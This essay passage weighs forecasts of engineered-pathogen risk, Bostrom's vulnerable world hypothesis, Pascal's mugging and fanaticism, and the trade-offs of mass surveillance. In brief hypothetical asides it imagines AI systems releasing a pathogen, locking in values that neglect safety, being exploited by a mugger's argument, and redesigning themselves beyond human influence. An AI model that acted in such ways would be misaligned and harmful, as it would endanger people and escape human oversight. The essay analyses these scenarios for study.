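| Engineered pathogen causes a catastrophe | 0.8% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogen causes extinction | 0.01% | 1% |

Nobody in the tournament forecast the yearly death rate that Clancy needed, so he had to derive it. For example, the experts gave a 1.22 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 per cent of people by 2030, and an 8 per cent chance by 2050. The implied yearly risk between those dates is

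1 − (0.92/0.9878)^(1/20) ≈ 0.35 per cent

He then allowed for the chance that another upheaval would come first, and assumed an average death toll for each size of pandemic. Finally, he fitted a sudden jump in risk around 2037 or 2038. Both groups expected the yearly risk to rise after 2030, but he calls this weak evidence because individual forecasts varied so much.

The experts' extinction figure, which could justify a pause, rests on very few people. Only 14 of the experts specialised in biological risk. Eight of those were graduate students, and only seven completed the final survey that asked about extinction. Williams warns that they are not a representative sample, because the organisers recruited partly from groups that study existential risk. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that 51 per cent of all the experts dropped out of the tournament, compared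 with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. Experts who stayed for months to discuss extinction may take the risk more seriously than their colleagues do.

Some of the experts' answers are also hard to reconcile. Their median forecast was zero biological weapons attacks that kill more than 100,000 people by 2050, but they gave an engineered pathogen an 8 per cent chance of killing more than 80 million by then. Williams suggests that they may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates of particular routes to disaster. Or they may have had other routes in mind, such as an AI releasing a pathogen.

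### Who was right?

After the tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of extinction from an engineered pathogen was about a tenth of what it had been before, while the experts' had risen slightly. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither group materially changed the other's views through debate. They consider this puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence impartially, but less so if people look for support for what they already think when they are unlikely to be embarrassed by a result soon.

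Clancy prefers the superforecasters partly because participants who were good at predicting other people's forecasts tended to expect less risk. The fifth of superforecasters who did this best put the chance of extinction from any cause at 0.4 per cent, and the fifth who did it worst put it at 7 per cent. He takes this as a sign that the first group understood the opposing arguments better. But people often assume that others think as they do, so those with typical views might predict other people's forecasts well even if their own views were wrong.

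He also suspects that the most worried participants are pessimistic in general. The third who were most concerned about AI gave a 0.14 per cent chance of a natural catastrophe, such as an asteroid impact or a supervolcano eruption, by 2100. The least concerned third gave 0.01 per cent. Concern about AI is no reason to expect more natural catastrophes, but the difference doesn't show which group was closer to the truth.

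By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. Both groups underestimated AI progress, especially the superforecasters. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts 8.6 per cent, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. Both groups also expected green hydrogen to become cheap much faster than it did.

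The institute found no significant correlation between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk. So far, the results give no reason to prefer either group's extinction figures.

In a newer test, on a question closer to Clancy's, superforecasters were more accurate than virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the results of a laboratory trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet and AI language models, while the other had only the internet. Superforecasters expected 16 per cent of the first group and 8 per cent of the second to complete the three main tasks. Virologists expected 40 and 30 per cent. In the trial, 5.2 per cent of the first group and 6.6 per cent of the second completed them, so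 there was no sign that the models helped.

After learning the trial's results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Beforehand, the middle half of their estimates had ranged from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold difference. The trial tested models from the summer of 2025, so it is a poor guide to what later models can do. In another survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent. The estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if AI gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

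How a question is asked may affect forecasts more than who answers it. In a related survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages. The experts' and superforecasters' implied extinction risks differ by a factor of only about 140. Both groups may be less affected by the format than the public, but nobody tested this in the tournament. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger acknowledges that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events.

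### Would it help to halve the number of destroyers?

Bostrom's estimate that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent depends even more on its assumptions.

If the residual contains R people and his logarithmic prior runs from 1 to R, halving the residual cuts the risk by log 2 / log R, which is 10 per cent for R = 1,000 and 5 per cent for R = 1,000,000. To halve the risk, the residual would have to shrink to the square root of R, for example from a million people to a thousand.

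His arithmetic is therefore correct for residuals of that size, but one of his examples leads to a different result. He suggests that a new technology might be about equally likely to let an average person kill one million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. Devastation means about 1.2 billion deaths, so even the weakest of these technologies would need only 1,200 users to cause it. If everyone in his residual of at least 8,000 people acted, halving it would leave at least 4,000, still more than enough in every case, so the risk would not fall.

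Halving the residual helps much more if each attempt will probably fail. If one success is enough to devastate civilization, and the residual would produce 0.1 successes on average, halving the residual cuts the risk almost in half, from 9.5 to 4.9 per cent. Bostrom would not call this a Type-1 vulnerability, because devastation isn't extremely likely, but governments would still have good reason to prevent it.

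### Growth models with deadly inventions

Economists have also modelled how a society might respond as its inventions become more dangerous. In Charles Jones's *Life and Growth*, inventors can work on ordinary technology or on technology that saves lives. As people become richer and extra consumption matters less to them, they put more of their research into safety, even if this slows economic growth.

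Clancy's scale of well-being illustrates this. A year of life is worth 2 at today's average income and about 4.3 at ten times that income. To avoid a 1 per cent risk of death, a person should be willing to give up about 2 per cent of income in the first case and 4 per cent in the second. Since the richer person has ten times the income, they should be willing to give up about 20 times as much money. Jones found that the share of research spending that goes to health has risen, which fits the model. But people may spend more on medicine without guarding against rare disasters.

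Trammell and Aschenbrenner rely on the same response when they argue that the risk of extinction may eventually fall. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers what happens if this response fails. In one scenario, the yearly risk of extinction rises in proportion to the logarithm of consumption. The paper also considers an advanced AI whose values become fixed before anyone discovers that consumption increases the risk. Such an AI may not take the necessary precautions.

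Suppose consumption doubles every 35 years and each doubling adds 0.01 percentage points to the yearly risk of extinction, starting from zero. The chance of surviving 1,000 years is then about 24 per cent, and of surviving 2,000 years about 0.3 per cent. The models show what each assumption implies, but economists have no record of extinctions from which to estimate how well safety spending works.

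### Named dangers and unknown ones

Clancy's risk figures cover only engineered viruses. He leaves out the dangers that science might create through nanotechnology or nuclear weapons, and any that nobody has thought of yet. His finding that the benefits outweigh the ordinary death toll therefore doesn't account for these other dangers.

The tournament's question about extinction from any cause included unknown dangers in principle, and the superforecasters' median answer was 1 per cent. According to a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, their separate medians were 0.38 per cent for AI, 0.074 per cent for nuclear war and 0.01 per cent for engineered pathogens. These add up to less than half of the total, so the forecasters may have been more worried about something else.

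But medians for separate causes don't have to add up to the median for the total. If three forecasters each gave a 3 per cent chance to a different cause and zero to the others, the median for every cause would be zero, while the median total would be 3 per cent. The unexplained half of the superforecasters' total is therefore not an estimate of unknown dangers.

The model can still show how large an unknown danger would have to be to change the decision. For someone who values the later future at 1,750 years of present well-being, a year of science is worth about 0.03 such years in the realistic version with the superforecasters' death rate. It stops being worthwhile if it adds an extinction risk of more than 0.03/1,750, or about 1 in 58,000. By the rule of three, showing with 95 per cent confidence that a constant yearly risk is below that level would take more than 170,000 years without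 an extinction.

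## Is the urn argument a case of Pascal's mugging?

If the later future in Clancy's model is worth a trillion years of present well-being instead of 1,750, an added extinction risk of 1 in 33 trillion would reverse the case for a year of science. Expected-value reasoning sets no lower limit on the probabilities that can matter, because a large enough stake can make up for any probability above zero. Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment about the consequences of this reasoning.

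### The mugger's offer

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below it, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

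Yudkowsky was thinking of a formal version of Occam's razor in which the prior for a hypothesis halves with every extra bit needed to describe it. Magic powers take many bits to describe, so the threat starts with a tiny prior. But the stranger can add another arrow to the number of victims with only a few more bits. If it takes ten, the prior falls by a factor of about 1,000 while the number of victims might rise from 7.6 trillion to the tower, so the stake grows much faster than the probability shrinks. Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than pay, but he couldn't satisfactorily explain why refusing was right. He worried that an AI built to reason this way would pay.

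Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, turned the problem into a dialogue with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten to bring a gun offers the mathematician Blaise Pascal a deal instead. Pascal's wallet holds 10 livres, which are worth one happy day to him. The mugger claims to come from the Seventh Dimension and to be able to grant any finite amount of happiness. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has such powers and will keep any promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days, so the expected gain is

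10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99 happy days

Pascal finds no flaw in this argument and hands over his wallet. He has already agreed that 2,000 happy days are exactly twice as good as 1,000, that the value of happiness has no upper limit, and that he is not averse to risk.

Pascal's own argument, now known as Pascal's wager, was that people should try to believe in God because an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. A traditional reply is that there are many possible gods, including one who admits only atheists to heaven, so the infinite rewards seem to cancel out. The mugger offers only finite rewards, which are harder to cancel. If a threat to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people is even slightly more credible than the opposite threat, the difference in probability multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3 still outweighs everything else.

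### The comparison in print

Few published critics, if any, seem to compare the urn argument with Pascal's mugging in detail. Tabarrok comes close, without mentioning Pascal's mugging, in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, where he writes that a small chance of catastrophe can easily outweigh a highly positive expected value of technology. In the comments on his essay, he interpreted Bostrom's surveillance scheme as an illustration of what "the massive expected values of existential risk might justify".

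The philosopher Huw Price (2023) discusses this problem in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, where he defends a similar principle, that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of an AI doomsday. He grants that his principle might seem to prohibit almost anything, if someone claims it could cause a big enough disaster. He answers that decision-makers have to rely on the expertise of the people who raise the concern, and that the probabilities claimed for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

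Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. The day before the launch, engineers at the company that supplied the booster seals warned that cold could make them fail, and managers overruled them. These engineers had designed the system whose failure they predicted. Nobody has that kind of expertise about a technology no one has thought of. His appeal to experts therefore helps with a danger like mirror life, which biologists can analyse, but not with dangers from undiscovered technologies.

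### Comparing the urn with the mugger

Pascal's mugging depends on a tiny probability, a stake that can grow faster than the claim's credibility falls, a claimant who profits, and equally credible rival claims. The vulnerable world hypothesis and a warning about one particular black ball fit this description to different degrees.

| | Mugger's promise | Vulnerable world hypothesis | A single black ball, with no known mechanism |
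|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1 in 10 quadrillion | Disputed, but hard to put nearly so low | Possibly minute |
| Stake | Anything the mugger likes to name | At least 1.2 billion deaths or economic collapse | Anything the person giving the warning likes to name |
| Who profits | The mugger | Some governments or companies might | Depends on who gives the warning |
| Rival claims | Equally credible | Some evidence on each side | Equally credible |

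The hypothesis is more probable than the claim that any particular invention is black, because it covers so many possible technologies. Suppose a million possible inventions each have an independent 1 in 100 million chance of being black. The chance that at least one is black is then about 1 per cent. Someone could reasonably dismiss a warning about any one of these inventions and still take the hypothesis seriously. A credence of 1 per cent is 100 trillion times as high as the one Pascal gave the mugger's claim.

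If only people now alive count, the most a black ball could do under Bostrom's ordinary hypothesis is kill about eight billion people. At the mugger's odds, the expected loss from killing them all would be less than a millionth of a life, or under an hour for one person. Ord and colleagues used a similar figure for the Large Hadron Collider. They noted that the loss of all future generations might be the greatest loss, but for their purposes they needed to assume only that destroying the Earth is at least as bad as 6.5 billion deaths.

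Counting future generations raises this ceiling enormously. Kent (2026), in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, calculates that one bound on the risk from a collider allows an expected loss of about 100,000 lives among people now alive, but very roughly 10 trillion if future people count. This version of the argument shares the most troublesome feature of Pascal's mugging, because someone who worries about extinction can raise the stakes by assuming a larger future population, without giving any new evidence about the danger.

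The mugger's request for Pascal's wallet is itself a reason to doubt that he has the powers he claims. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, point out that a being with nearly unlimited powers would hardly need Pascal's money. Suppose such a being is a thousandth as likely as an ordinary swindler to ask for it. By Bayes' theorem, the request should then lower Pascal's credence that the mugger has such powers from one in a quadrillion to about one in a quintillion.

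Warnings about technology can also serve someone's interests. A government might want surveillance powers, or a company might want rules that hold back its competitors. But people who profit from a technology have a motive to dismiss warnings about it, and some of the scientists who warned against mirror bacteria had hoped to make mirror cells themselves. Pascal also has only the mugger's word, whereas anyone can check Bostrom's argument for themselves.

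Hiller and Hasan's main reply is that another stranger might reward Pascal with 1,000 quadrillion happy days for refusing the mugger. This seems no less likely than the mugger keeping the promise, but Pascal overlooks it because the mugger has drawn his attention to only one side of the choice. When he considers both, the possibilities cancel and he can keep his wallet. The same reply works against a warning that some harmless-looking line of research will lead to a black ball in a way nobody can describe, because the research might equally lead to the antidote that saves everyone.

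The symmetry between two opposite disasters breaks when someone can describe a mechanism for only one of them. Biologists have explained how mirror bacteria could cause a plague, but nobody has a comparable explanation of how refusing to make them would cause one. For the hypothesis as a whole, the evidence is mixed, because people have made both deadlier weapons and better medicines. If only people now alive are counted, the two sides don't have to cancel exactly, because a difference of one in a trillion between the probabilities of the two disasters changes the expected loss by only 0.008 of a life. With 10⁵² future people at stake, the same difference changes it by 10⁴⁰ lives.

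The hypothesis in its ordinary form is therefore not a case of Pascal's mugging, although a warning about one black ball that nobody can describe comes very close.

### Where does the substantial probability come from?

This verdict rests mostly on the claim that the probability is not tiny. Defenders of work on existential risk often say the same about their own cause. The Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopedia entry *Pascal's mugging* says that people misapply the term to any case with high stakes, whatever its probability, and compares efforts to reduce existential risk with voting. Similarly, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill point out that wearing a bicycle helmet isn't considered fanatical, even though cycling 35 miles carries only about a one in a million risk of death.

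The philosopher David Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, objects to one way people arrive at a substantial probability, which he calls the "nontrivial probability gambit". When a critic argues that a dramatic claim about the future is implausible and lacks evidence, the defender offers no new evidence, but replies that the claim surely deserves at least a 1 per cent credence and that, with such high stakes, 1 per cent is enough.

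Thorstad is mainly concerned with a strong form of the time of perils hypothesis. It says that the risk of existential catastrophe is perhaps 10 to 20 per cent this century, falls to a ten-thousandth or a hundred-thousandth of that level within a few centuries, and then stays low for perhaps a million or a billion years. Each of these three claims needs its own support. Someone who gives the first claim a credence of 10 per cent, and each later claim 10 per cent given the earlier ones, should give the whole hypothesis only 0.1 per cent. Thorstad thinks that even 10⁻¹⁵ is not obviously too low.

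He also argues that anyone can invent a high-stakes claim. His example is a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols. The sensible response is to call this implausible, not to invent a rival story with the opposite result. Detailed stories about the future exclude one another, so most must have very low probabilities.

The case for a project weakens quickly if its defender keeps answering objections by claiming only a small chance that each is mistaken. Suppose a project looks 100 million times as valuable as its best alternative, and its defender answers three objections by claiming a 1 in 1,000 chance that each is mistaken. If the project needs all three to be mistaken and the chances are independent, its expected value falls by a factor of a billion, to a tenth of the alternative's.

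The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, whom Thorstad quotes, imagines a future with about 2 to the power of a quadrillion happy minds and suggests that even a 1 in a trillion chance of it would outweigh more ordinary estimates. Dividing such a number by a trillion makes almost no difference, so a critic would gain little by lowering the probability slightly further, which is the trap Yudkowsky described.

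Thorstad was not writing about the urn, and his objections apply more strongly to some claims about it than to others. A story about one black ball, with a particular design and date, is so detailed that it should start with a very low credence. Bostrom's hypothesis is much less specific, since any dangerous set of capabilities at any time would make it true. Its probability therefore does not have to be low just because there are many rival stories, but nothing requires it to be high either. A defender who says "surely at least 1 per cent" without giving reasons is making the gambit Thorstad criticises.

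The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, whom Thorstad had criticized, replied in the comments that he had only been explaining how expected value works. Thorstad had called the arguments for the time of perils inconclusive in an earlier paper, and Yetter-Chappell argued that an inconclusive case can still justify action. He said his figure of 1 per cent was an illustration for readers who found it reasonable. He also thought the time of perils far more credible than the time of carols. Another commenter concluded that the real dispute must be about how low the credence should be.

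Yetter-Chappell is right about the logic, but defenders of the vulnerable world hypothesis still have to argue for the probability. They can at least cite the history of nuclear weapons and the warning about mirror bacteria. These cases do not establish 1 per cent or any other figure, but they do make 1 in 10 quadrillion absurdly low, because nobody understands the future of physics and biology well enough to be that certain.

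Acting on the hypothesis requires a higher probability than that. A precaution that did as much harm as a million deaths would have to lower the probability of 1.2 billion deaths by at least 1 in 1,200 to be worthwhile. Showing that the urn argument is not a case of Pascal's mugging does not show that the probability is anywhere near this high.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

The simplest way to resist the mugger is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. Thorstad lists three proposed thresholds. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician, suggested about 1 in 100,000, and the mathematician Émile Borel suggested 1 in a million. The philosopher Bradley Monton suggested 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is just high enough to dismiss Bostrom's mugger.

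Ignoring probabilities below a threshold makes decisions depend on how people divide up the possibilities. Hiller and Hasan imagine that Pascal fears the mugger will knock him out in about ten seconds. The blow might come one quadrillionth of a second after the ten-second mark, or two, or three, and each possibility has a tiny probability. If Pascal ignores them all, he has no reason to step back.

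The urn raises the same problem. In the example with a million inventions, each has a 1 in 100 million chance of being black, which is below both Condorcet's and Borel's thresholds. A government that ignored them one at a time would ignore a combined risk of 1 per cent. It could avoid this by adding up similar risks before applying the threshold, but it would need a rule for deciding which risks belong together, because the risk would exceed the threshold if it grouped all future inventions but could fall below it if it assessed each research grant separately.

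### Limiting how much anything can be worth

Pascal is also vulnerable to the mugger because he puts no upper limit on value. Suppose instead that no outcome could be worth more to him than 10¹⁵ happy days, about four times the combined lifespans of everyone now alive. At the mugger's odds, even the best possible outcome would add only a tenth of a day in expected value, so Pascal could refuse any promise, however large.

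This limit would hardly affect the ordinary vulnerable world hypothesis. If 1.2 billion people each lost 40 years of life, they would lose about 1.8 × 10¹³ days in total, which is less than 2 per cent of the limit. A limit on value mainly weakens arguments that depend on vast future populations.

Limiting value in this way has a drawback when outcomes are already very good. For example, let the value of x happy days be 10¹⁵ × x/(x + 10¹⁵). Small numbers of days count almost in full, and the total always stays below 10¹⁵. Someone with 10¹⁸ happy days ahead has already reached 99.9 per cent of that limit. Making their life ten times as long would add only 0.09 per cent of the limit, so they would not accept even a 0.1 per cent risk of losing everything for it.

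### Penalising claims of vast influence

Another option is to lower the probability of a claim in proportion to the number of people it would put in someone's power. Few people can ever decide the fate of N others, so the prior that a given person is in that position might be about 1/N. Multiplying this by N lives gives an expected stake of about one life, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number. Yudkowsky considers this "leverage penalty" in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013). He sees no better prior than one that combines it with the usual penalty for complexity, but he admits that it has an odd consequence. If N is 3↑↑↑↑3, no evidence a person could ever see would overcome the penalty, even if the mugger gave a spectacular display of magic.

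The penalty is less of a problem for an ordinary black ball. In 1933, about two billion people were alive, so the prior probability that any given one of them would be the first to see how to make a nuclear weapon might have been 1 in two billion. Szilard could overcome odds like that with evidence from physics. A prior against vast influence would therefore be a poor reason to ignore a physicist with a calculation, even though it would be a good reason to distrust a stranger who claims to hold everyone's fate.

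Hiller and Hasan's Pascal tries a related defence. He lets the chance that the mugger will deliver x happy days be

1 / (10⁶ × (x + 1,000))

The expected reward from any promise is then less than a millionth of a day. The mugger replies that for every promise of x days, 2ˣ colleagues are silently promising the same. Pascal finds this hard to believe, but the expected rewards from all the promises they might make add up to infinity, and dividing by 1,000 quadrillion to reflect his doubts does not change that. He can escape by choosing probabilities that fall much faster as the promises grow, but his only reason for choosing them is that they let him keep his wallet.

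### Beckstead and Thomas's paradox

The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that any solution has a serious drawback. In their story, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. This seems a good trade. The devil then offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and keeps making offers, each time multiplying the reward by ten and the probability by 0.999.

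After 50,000 trades, the person has exchanged a certain year of life for a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years. The ticket works with a probability of only 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 5 × 10²¹, and if it fails, they get no years at all.

The person can respond in three ways. They can accept the final ticket as better than the certain year, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. They can refuse one of the trades, turning down a reward ten times as large, or much larger, to avoid a slight fall in probability. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity, and the upper limit on value is an example. Or they can hold that each ticket is better than the one before it but that the last is not better than the first, in which case they cannot rank the tickets consistently.

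Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) argues for accepting the gamble. Fanaticism is the view that, for any modest good and any probability above zero, a gamble with that probability of a large enough finite reward is better than getting the modest good for certain. His test case is a choice between a charity that will certainly save one person from malaria and speculative physics research with a tiny chance of making vast numbers of happy lives possible.

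Wilkinson thinks people who reject fanaticism face worse problems. Their choices may depend on remote events they cannot affect, such as how happy the ancient Egyptians were. For example, if value has a limit and past lives count towards the total, a happier ancient Egypt brings the total closer to the limit, so new lives add less. They may also fail to rank two options the way they already know they would if they learned more.

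In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, the philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell replies that the general principles behind these objections also conflict with fanaticism. One such principle is that a choice should not depend on events it cannot affect. A fanatic who considers gambles with infinitely many possible prizes cannot always obey that principle either. The Egyptian example is therefore a problem for both sides, and Wilkinson cannot use the principle in its general form to defend fanaticism.

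Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) uses stochastic dominance to keep most of the ordinary advice of expected value without requiring anyone to pay for extremely unlikely rewards. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. Paying the mugger does not dominate keeping the wallet, because Pascal would very likely end up a day worse off.

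But Pascal is also uncertain about how much value the world will contain regardless of what he does, and this background uncertainty can make a gamble dominant. Suppose this uncertainty follows a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve whose tails shrink exponentially on a scale of a million happy days. The mugger's gamble can then dominate only if the chance of getting the reward is above about one in a million, however large the reward is.

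This cut-off depends on the person's uncertainty about everything else. If the scale of that uncertainty were 10¹⁷ days, roughly the lifetimes of 430 generations of eight billion people, Bostrom's mugger would get the wallet. Someone who cares about the whole future might well be that uncertain. So stochastic dominance protects Pascal only from probabilities small enough compared with his background uncertainty.

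A supporter of the vulnerable world hypothesis does not need to settle most of this dispute. The devil's trades bring the probability to 1 per cent after about 4,600 trades and to the mugger's odds after about 36,800. A rule that refuses only the very late trades would let Pascal turn down the mugger, but it gives no reason to ignore a 1 per cent risk of 1.2 billion deaths.

### Kent on speculative physics

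Kent faces the same problem, but he wants to encourage a line of research. He thinks physicists may find a theory underlying quantum theory, which could make much more powerful computers possible and so transform AI. His starting hypothesis is that people have perhaps 30 years left to steer fundamental physics before AI takes over. If the discovery is coming, he would much rather have people make it while they are still designing AI systems and their safeguards than have AI make it later, when it is redesigning itself and people have little influence.

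He gives his credence in each of the main hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Credence |
|---|---|
| Gravity does not follow quantum theory | 25% |
| Measurements beyond quantum theory are possible | 10% |
| They would make computing much more powerful in theory | 4% |
| They would do so in the medium term | 1% |
| New physical laws are connected with consciousness | 20% |
| These laws would make computing much more powerful in theory | 12% |
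| They would do so in the medium term | 1% |

Kent recognises that many readers will find these figures high. He answers that thoughtful physicists disagree about the foundations of quantum theory, and that scientists have tended to be overconfident in the theories of their day. He has also bet the physicist Renato Renner that physics will go beyond standard quantum measurement theory by 2040. Renner stakes 100 cases of wine and Kent stakes one, so Kent expects to gain if he puts the chance above 1 in 101. The bet therefore supports a credence of about 1 per cent, but not necessarily 10 per cent.

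He names Pascal's mugging as a danger for his own argument. Before anyone acts on the product of a probability and an impact, he wants at least a lower bound on the probability, an upper bound on the impact, and a search for other hypotheses with an equal or larger product. The mugging fails all three requirements, because Pascal cannot defend a lower bound on the probability that the mugger is honest, the mugger accepts no upper bound on the reward, and a search would find any number of other strangers with equally good offers.

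Kent does not claim to have met these requirements, and calls for a larger joint effort to examine the questions. He says that even credences 1,000 times lower than his would justify supporting the research, unless worries about mugging require people to scale down the impact very heavily. A thousandth of 1 per cent is 1 in 100,000, which is about where Condorcet would start to ignore a probability, but is ten times Borel's threshold and 20 billion times Monton's.

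The later steps of the argument have weaker support than the physics. Kent gives detailed reasons to doubt that quantum theory is complete, but the case for research also requires that an early discovery by people would lead to a better future than a later one by AI, which he lists as an open question. People might also use a much more powerful kind of computer to build advanced AI before its safeguards were ready. If that is more likely, the same large impact becomes a reason to delay the research.

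## Can the argument be stretched to justify any policy?

People who want to ban research, speed it up or put everyone under surveillance could all appeal to a black ball that nobody has described. Bostrom makes the narrower argument that comprehensive surveillance and effective global governance would protect civilization against many kinds of black ball, which is a reason to favour them. He says the strength of this reason is "roughly proportional" to the probability of his hypothesis, so someone who thinks the hypothesis has a 20% chance of being true should give the reason about twice as much weight as someone who thinks it has a 10% chance.

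Anyone who uses the argument to support surveillance or stronger global governance would still have to weigh their other effects. Bostrom mentions that surveillance could help despots prevent rebellion, and that people who think everything they do is on record may become timid and conventional. A world government would be a single point of failure, because a regime with bad ideas might never allow anyone to try better ones. But stronger governance could reduce crime, prevent wars and promote trade. He doesn't say whether the benefits outweigh the harms.

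Bostrom also limits the powers that his hypothesis supports. Police would need to be able to stop acts that almost everyone condemns, and global institutions would need to settle disputes that could otherwise end in devastation. The hypothesis doesn't justify policing opinions. But it doesn't require the new powers to be legitimate either. Bostrom notes that, in theory, it would be enough to have one dominant superpower that could impose a plan on everyone else in an emergency.

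### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates intensive surveillance with a scheme he calls the High-tech Panopticon, after Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison where one guard could watch every inmate. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI software analyses the video and sound in real time and alerts an official if it detects something suspicious. The official can question the wearer or send the police or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them, as in most buildings and cars. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both people and machines monitor the officials. Bostrom says he gave the tag its Orwellian name to remind readers how others might use such a system.

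Bostrom estimates that the surveillance system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world GDP, and might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime. Its value against black balls depends on how reliably it can pick out dangerous people. If there are 8,000 of them among eight billion, and the software wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000 each year, officials would face eight million false alarms a year, or a thousand for every dangerous person. In the "easy nukes" story, Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would be 800,000 innocent prisoners.

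Some work is hard to judge even under observation. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, an online discussion of the working paper, one commenter imagines an official who intercepts a program written in a basement but cannot understand it. Another replies that the programmer's goals may be easier to work out than the code, for instance from what the programmer has been reading.

Surveillance does little about some of the vulnerabilities Bostrom describes. In a Type-0 accident, where a technology carries a hidden risk, an official watching the scientists would probably miss the danger too. When rival states have an incentive to strike first, Bostrom thinks better domestic control could make matters worse, since governments have fought the bloodiest wars using efficient taxation, conscription and propaganda. This is why he pairs surveillance with global governance.

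### Why not wait for the danger to appear?

Bostrom doubts that governments would have time to act if they waited until somebody found a black ball. A system like the Panopticon would take many years to build, on top of the years needed to win political support. Governments might have only days or hours of warning, for example if a blogger worked out how anyone could use a laboratory's published result to cause mass destruction.

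International agreements can take even longer. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, and the world spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear arms, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Bostrom acknowledges that governments did better with the 1987 agreement on CFCs.

He therefore considers building the surveillance system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He concedes that this "turnkey totalitarianism" would be risky even if nobody intended to use it. Designers could reduce the risk by requiring several independent bodies to agree before the system operates, and by showing officials only the information they need. He adds that starting the project carefully in calm times might keep people from starting a more dangerous one in a panic.

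Robin Hanson is more sceptical about preparing early. In *Foom update* (2022), he points out that ways of controlling a thing usually depend on its details, so people have mostly waited for concrete examples. In the year 1000, nobody could have done much useful thinking about how to control cars or international courts. He also worries, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that if many people warn about AI before the problem is acute, the public will learn to dismiss such warnings, including the ones that matter.

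Bostrom's scheme avoids part of this difficulty, because cameras work the same way whatever people are doing. But someone still has to specify what the software should flag as suspicious. Before Szilard's discovery in the "easy nukes" story, nobody would have programmed it to react to a person holding a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. A government could install the cameras and train the police in advance, but it could add the description of the danger only after the discovery, and might have to do so within hours.

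### One danger, four policies

Critics can object that an unspecified danger could be used to justify any remedy. If nobody knows what a black ball looks like, nobody can show that a given measure is excessive, or even that it would help. Bostrom's broad definition of technology makes this worse because it includes institutions and ideologies, so a world surveillance state could itself be a black ball.

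| Policy | How an undescribed black ball could support it | What its supporters have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Ban risky research | People can't draw a ball if they leave the urn alone | The world is safe enough with the technology it has |
| Speed up research | The antidote may arrive in time | An antidote exists and people can deploy it |
| Watch everyone | The police could stop anyone who tries to use the black ball | The police would recognise the attempt |
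| Refuse to watch everyone | The surveillance state could be the black ball | The state is more dangerous than what it would prevent |

A supporter of any of these policies can start from the premise that the urn may hold a black ball. Since the policies conflict, that premise alone can't justify any of them. Which policy the argument supports depends entirely on the assumptions in the last column.

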